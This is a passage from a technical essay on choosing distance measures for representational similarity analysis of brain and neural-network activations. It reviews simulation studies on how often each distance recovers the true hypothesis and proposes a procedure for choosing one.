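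They generated the responses in two ways. In the direct version, a response was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. In the geometry-based version, they computed correlation distances between the stimuli, then used multidimensional scaling to turn the table of distances into coordinates. The response was either proportional to the first coordinate or an S-shaped function of it, again with noise. The table shows how often the true hypothesis won in the geometry-based version, with a Pearson score for the two distances. Regression predicts the responses from the features without using distances.

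| Method | Proportional response | S-shaped response |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Euclidean distance | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| Regression | 97.1% | 95.9% |

The success of correlation distance is partly circular, because the researchers had used it to build the geometry. In a control that supports this reading, they rotated the axes by replacing the features with their principal components, without rescaling them. Euclidean distance gave the same results as before, but correlation distance found the true hypothesis less often. In the direct version, where the researchers used no distance to generate the responses, the same rotation made correlation distance more accurate.

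Whitening the features lowered recovery for both distances in every version. With Euclidean distance, recovery fell to close to 50% in the geometry-based version with a proportional response. A likely reason is that the response followed a direction in which the features varied a lot, and whitening reduced the variation in that direction to match the other nineteen.

Real data gave the opposite ranking of the two distances. Gao and colleagues tested two hypotheses against the time people take to recognise each of 4,026 English words as a word. One hypothesis described each word by nine measures of its frequency, the other by nine ratings of its emotional content. Earlier research gives strong reasons to expect frequency to fit better, and on the full set it did under every distance. In random samples of 50 words, it fitted better in 98.2% of samples under Euclidean distance but only 72.8%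 under correlation distance. The nine frequency measures largely rise and fall together, so most of the information is in their overall level, which pattern centring removes. Rotation moves most of that level onto one coordinate, where pattern centring removes less of it, and this raised the figure for correlation distance to 99.0%.

Recovery rates also depend on features unrelated to the response. In the direct version, adding 40 irrelevant features to both hypotheses raised recovery under correlation distance from 91.6% to 98.5%. Raising the correlations among ten irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered recovery to 76.1%. In both cases the true hypothesis and the responses stayed the same.

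These simulations varied the distance between the hypotheses' feature vectors, and the response was a single number per stimulus, so they provide little direct evidence about distances between activations. They do show that the recovery rate depends on how the data are generated as well as on the distance, so one can't assume that the 99.0% rate would hold in another study.

A method that is good at finding the true hypothesis may be less good at telling a strong signal from a weak one, an ability that matters when a researcher compares one hypothesis across two layers or two networks. With direct responses, regression and correlation distance were almost equally accurate at choosing between hypotheses. In separate simulations, also with direct responses, the dataset with the stronger signal scored higher in 80.7% of cases under regression but in only 67.3% under correlation distance.

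### Noise in the distances

Another set of simulations more closely resembles a study of activations. Each stimulus produced a pattern over 121 simulated voxels, measured in three runs. Ten features affected the voxels, and the rival hypothesis replaced only one of them. The table shows how often each method found the true hypothesis with 200 stimuli and strong noise. *Pattern component modelling* calculates how probable the activations are under each hypothesis, without using distances.

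| Method | Independent noise | Noise correlated between voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| Crossnobis distance | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Correlation distance | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| Pattern component modelling | 94.7% | 98.4% |

Crossnobis distance, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, did better than squared Euclidean distance only when the noise was correlated. The comparison can't separate the effect of cross-validation from that of whitening. Gao and colleagues emphasise the gain of 6.7 percentage points, but the gap between crossnobis and correlation distance is much larger.

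A likely reason for that gap is that noise changes the length of a state's vector, which adds error to the squared Euclidean distance for every pair that includes the state. Correlation distance divides by the length, which removes much of this shared error. Cross-validation doesn't remove this random error.

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, instead account for shared errors through the comparison score. Suppose states A, B and C have the same true activation, and their measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ² per unit. In each unit, the measured differences A − B and A − C both have variance 2σ², and their covariance is σ² because both contain A's error. Their correlation is therefore ½. Because the errors are normal, squaring the differences also squares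 their correlation, so the errors in the two squared distances have a correlation of ¼. Distances that share no state have independent errors.

Let *V* be the covariance matrix of these errors, *d* the list of measured distances and *m* the list of predicted ones. The whitened score is

*d*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*m* / √((*d*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*d*)(*m*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*m*))

This formula whitens the errors in the list of distances but does not change the activations. Without *V*, it is the ordinary cosine score. Centring *d* and *m* first, by subtracting each one's average, gives a whitened Pearson score.

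With *k* states, the errors have the largest variance in the average of all distances. The variance is half as large in patterns where one state is far from all the others, and smaller by a further factor of *k*/2 in all remaining patterns. The whitened score therefore gives less weight to evidence that particular states are far from all others, by a factor of 2 for the four rooms and 6 for the twelve months.

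In the four-room example, part of the corridor's advantage comes from this kind of evidence, because the long vectors for A and D put both rooms far from the rest. With squared Euclidean distances, the ordinary Pearson scores are 0.83 for the corridor and 0.52 for the ring. Whitening changes them to 0.74 for the corridor and 0.65 for the ring, so the corridor still fits better, but by much less.

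Whitened cosine scores need a baseline because even a hypothesis that puts all four rooms equally far apart scores 0.81, compared with 0.91 for the corridor and 0.88 for the ring. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend comparing every hypothesis with this equal-distance one.

In simulations modelled on three fMRI experiments, with 5, 31 and 92 conditions, ordinary scores found the true hypothesis clearly less often than pattern component modelling, which is the best possible method when signal and noise are normally distributed. Whitened scores often came close to pattern component modelling, and their advantage over ordinary scores grew with the number of conditions. If the researcher uses ordinary squared distances and assumes independent noise, the whitened cosine score equals linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between two networks.

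Errors can also be biased towards one hypothesis. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no true differences and a noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. One hypothesis grouped the conditions as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the other as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. With ordinary distances and a Pearson score, the hypothesis that grouped neighbours fit better in 76.8% of the simulated datasets. With cross-validated distances and a cosine score, each hypothesis fit better in half of them.

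A similar bias could arise in a language model if a researcher takes the activations for March and April from the same documents and those for March and September from different ones. Features specific to a document would then make neighbouring months look alike, which favours the circle. Cross-validation removes this bias only if each document falls entirely within one set. But when the noise was independent between conditions, cross-validated distances found the true hypothesis less often than ordinary distances with a Pearson score, although the difference shrank as the number of sets grew.

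### Using a classifier's mistakes as the standard

Nobody knows the true hypothesis for a real brain or network, so some researchers evaluate distances against another standard. Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues (2019) argue in *Measures of Neural Similarity* that similar states should be easy to confuse. They trained a classifier on fMRI recordings to tell each pair of stimuli apart, then checked how well each distance predicted which pairs the classifier confused.

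In one dataset, 20 people saw 16 geometric shapes, and in the other, 14 people saw 54 photographs. For the shapes, Euclidean distance and closely related distances agreed best with the classifier. For the photographs, Mahalanobis distance with a regularised covariance agreed best, and Euclidean distance did worse than correlation distance. Correlation distance was never the best in either dataset. Within each dataset, the ranking of the distances was almost the same in all twelve brain regions, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, but the correlation between the two datasets' rankings was −0.27.

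Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the stimuli may explain the difference. The shapes varied in four independent properties, such as colour and size, while the properties of photographs vary together in complicated ways. The tasks also differed, as did the amount of data, with six recording runs for the shapes and sixteen for the photographs. Mahalanobis distance needs a good estimate of the covariance. For the shapes, a version that used only the variances did better than correlation distance, while the version with a full, unregularised covariance did worse. The brain may therefore have used the same kind of similarity for the shapes and the photographs.

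Using confusability as the standard should favour Mahalanobis distance by noise covariance when there is enough data to estimate it, because with normal noise the accuracy of the best linear readout depends only on that distance. The researchers reply that the best distance differed between the two datasets even though a linear classifier was the most accurate in both. They also ran a check without a classifier. They took a photograph and two others, one of which showed an object of the same shape, and tested which of the two was closer to the first in the brain recordings. Across 14 measures, success at this task correlated with agreement with the classifier at 0.63. The check is useful, but it relies on the same recordings and assumes that shape should determine how similar two patterns are.

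Using confusability as the standard has a more basic problem in artificial networks, because with enough inputs a classifier may separate every pair of states almost perfectly, leaving too few mistakes to rank the 66 pairs of months. Confusability also suits only some hypotheses, such as one about which states a readout can tell apart. A hypothesis about equal spacing along a line needs a different test.

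In *Validity of neural distance measures in representational similarity analysis*, a one-page conference abstract, Soto, Martin and colleagues judge distances by a different standard, how well measurement preserves them. They simulated neural responses to faces, then simulated measurements by taking randomly weighted sums of those responses, roughly as an fMRI voxel does. They computed each distance before and after this step and compared the results. Over 100 simulations, the inner product best preserved the order of the pairs of responses, followed by regularised Mahalanobis, city-block (the sum of absolute differences) and Euclidean distance. Most other measures, including cosine and correlation, did poorly.

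Soto and colleagues recommend the inner product on these grounds. But a similarity measure can be wrong for a hypothesis even if the measurement process preserves it well. If all neural responses are positive, for instance, the inner product may depend mainly on how active the neurons are overall, which a weighted sum easily preserves. For artificial networks, the result matters mainly if the researcher first compresses the activations with a random projection.

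### Distances fitted to the data

One can also fit the distance instead of choosing it. A general squared distance between *x* and *y* is (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*WW*ᵀ(*x* − *y*), where *W* is a matrix. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance are special cases. Fitting *W* separately for each hypothesis gives each one the distance that suits it best, which can make the hypotheses hard to tell apart.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how hard. They used 4.5 million human judgments in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The candidates were 20 image networks, each of which predicts that the two pictures with the most similar activations belong together. The researchers proceeded as follows:

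1. For each network, they fitted a matrix *W* that made its activations predict the human choices.
2. They adjusted the randomness of its predictions until simulated responses were as variable as human ones. For people, the majority's choice predicted one person's answer 67.8% of the time.
3. They generated artificial judgments from one of these fitted networks.
4. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to the artificial judgments and checked which one best predicted judgments about new pictures.

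Guessing would find the true network 5% of the time. The recovery rate was below 20% with a few thousand judgments, below 50% with 100,000, and below 80% with 4.2 million. All these comparisons used held-out pictures, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the errors. Giving every network the same number of features didn't raise the rate.

The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), often predicted best when another network had generated the data. Four networks ranked worse than second on average on data they had generated themselves. Avitan and Golan found that the networks whose geometry changed most during fitting were the hardest to recover. Fitting moves all the networks towards the same human judgments, which removes differences that would have identified them.

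Restricting *W* improved recovery of the true hypothesis but made predictions less accurate. A researcher who chooses a method by predictive accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose the one that identifies the true hypothesis least often. These numbers apply to human judgments and this set of networks, and neural recordings may behave differently. Real studies of people also differ, because the true model is not among the candidates.

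Simulations by Gao and colleagues show the same effect with voxel patterns. Fitting the features' weights raised the average score on new stimuli from 0.367 to 0.616 for the true hypothesis and from 0.333 to 0.585 for its rival, so the gap between them shrank slightly. When the noise was strong and correlated between voxels, fitting lowered recovery of the true hypothesis from 72.8% to 67.6%.

Fitting is still sometimes the right choice, for example when a hypothesis allows any linear map between beliefs and activations. The fit must then be tested on held-out states. Schütt and colleagues set a minimum of six states for this test, because each half then contains three states and so three distances. For twelve states, they suggest three groups of four. Each group contains six distances, so a single split tests only 18 of the 66 distances. Averaging over several splits makes the result depend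 less on which distances a split happens to test.

### A procedure for choosing a distance

No single distance was best in all of these studies, so researchers need a way to choose one for their own case. The steps below start from the hypothesis and use the real scores only at the end.

1. **State what the hypothesis predicts,** from neighbour relations to exact distances, because this determines which distances can test it.
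2. **List the distances that fit this prediction, before computing any score.** Include where to record, how to centre, which covariance to use and how much to shrink it, since each of these can change the verdict as much as the name of the distance.
3. **Use matching distances for the hypothesis and the activations.** A true hypothesis can score badly if the researcher whitens only the activations, as the map of four towns did. Crossnobis distance estimates squared distances, so it belongs with squared predictions.
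4. **Plant each hypothesis in realistic activations and measure recovery.** A distance that can't find a hypothesis she planted herself can't provide evidence about the real network.
5. **Report which hypothesis fits best under every distance on the list.** Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on a choice that the hypothesis doesn't settle.

The fourth step takes the most work. The researcher turns each hypothesis geometry into points, for example by multidimensional scaling, and places them along random directions in a space with as many dimensions as the layer. She scales the points so that the simulated states differ about as much as the real ones. She then adds the other components of real activations, such as the common offset, the variation between inputs for the same state, and differences in word frequency. Finally, she runs the complete analysis, and she repeats the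 whole procedure many times for each hypothesis.

The four rooms show that the unrelated differences are essential. In this example, the corridor is four points on a line, spaced 1 apart, and the ring is the four corners of a square with sides of 1. In the last two rows of the table, another unit has an activation of 2 for rooms that the agent visits by day (A and D) and −2 for those it visits by night (B and C). The scores are Pearson correlations under Euclidean distance.

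| Planted hypothesis | Day–night unit | Corridor's score | Ring's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | absent | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Ring | absent | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Corridor | present | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Ring | present | −0.30 | 0.53 |

In clean activations, Euclidean distance always identifies the true hypothesis, whether it is the ring or the corridor. With the day–night unit, the ring fits better whichever hypothesis is true, and its score is nearly the same in both cases. A researcher who found a ring score of 0.54 in a real network with such a unit would therefore have no reason to believe in the ring, though she would need the result from the planted corridor to know this.

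Schütt and colleagues ran a realistic test of this kind for fMRI. They took the activations of one layer of AlexNet, an image network, and simulated how voxels would average them, blood flow would delay the signal and noise would distort it. They then tried to identify the layer from the simulated data. Another layer fitted significantly better than the true one in only 1.5% of cases, but they warn that the rate would be higher if the candidates were more similar.

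Planting has the same weakness as Gao and colleagues' simulations. If a researcher plants the ring as an exact Euclidean square, Euclidean distance will recover it well. It is therefore better to plant each hypothesis in several ways, such as with vectors of equal and unequal length, or on a straight and a bent curve. A distance that recovers the true hypothesis in all these cases is a safer choice than one that recovers it perfectly in a single favourable case.

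The score differences in the real data also need a test. Researchers who study several copies of a network might check whether one hypothesis fits better in most copies. Schütt and colleagues simulated the equivalent for human subjects. Their two hypotheses fitted equally well over 1,000 conditions, but each simulated experiment used only a sample of these. Tests based only on the variation between subjects gave false positives in up to 60% of cases, and the rate grew with the number of subjects. More copies of a network would therefore not make up for a small sample of board positions. The twelve months don't have this problem because they are the whole population.

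### Whether many distances invite selective reporting

One objection to using a list of distances is that it gives a researcher several chances to get the result she wants. Suppose two hypotheses fit equally well and each of four distances independently favours one at random. At least one distance would then favour her preferred hypothesis 94% of the time. If she reported only that distance, the result would be worthless.

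Reporting all four distances makes the test stricter, because under the same assumptions they would all agree on a researcher's hypothesis only 6% of the time. Real distances tend to agree more often than this because they are computed from the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate experiments. Reporting a single distance doesn't avoid the problem, since readers can't tell whether she tried others first unless she registered her choice in advance.

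The objection does apply to long lists. If the list includes a distance with poor recovery, that distance can make a sound result look fragile, and a researcher who dislikes the result can add such distances until one favours a different hypothesis. This is another reason to measure recovery before looking at the real scores. The researcher can then remove a distance for failing to find planted hypotheses, without knowing which hypothesis it favours on the real data.

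### Confounds that no distance removes

A hypothesis may fit best under every distance because of another feature of the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this with image networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and another on the same photographs with a single added pixel, whose position revealed the category. The second network relied completely on the pixel and classified at about chance level without it.

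Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. On pictures with the pixel, the dissimilarity matrices of the two networks matched almost as well as those of two networks trained normally. The match was much weaker with other pixel positions or on pictures without the pixel. They call the misleading match a mimic effect, and its dependence on the stimuli a modulation effect.

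Recordings from the visual cortex of macaques gave similar results. A network that used only a small patch in each picture matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did. For human recordings, it was enough to place the pixels for faces near those for bodies, and the pixels for living things far from those for objects, without deriving the positions from the brain data. Many properties of natural images probably follow such a hierarchy, so similar confounds could occur by accident. The experiments don't show that such a confound explains any particular published result.

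The problem arises because two different properties can predict the same table, not because of the choice of distance. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the confound is present in every part of the data. Dujmović and colleagues see less danger in comparing a system with tables built from explicit theories, as a formal world model allows, than in comparing two complex systems with each other, since each table then at least corresponds to a definite claim.

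Two hypotheses written out as explicit tables can still have the same distances. Suppose each of the four rooms, from A to D, is one degree warmer than the one before. The temperature differences are then 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, the same as the corridor's distances. The corridor would therefore score the same for a network that represented only the temperature as for one that represented the doors, under every activation distance and every comparison score.

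Only different inputs can separate the two explanations. If the network can handle new buildings, the researcher could use one with the same doors but with rooms 0, 2, 1 and 3 degrees warmer than room A. The two tables then have a correlation of 0.40, so the activations can fit one better than the other.
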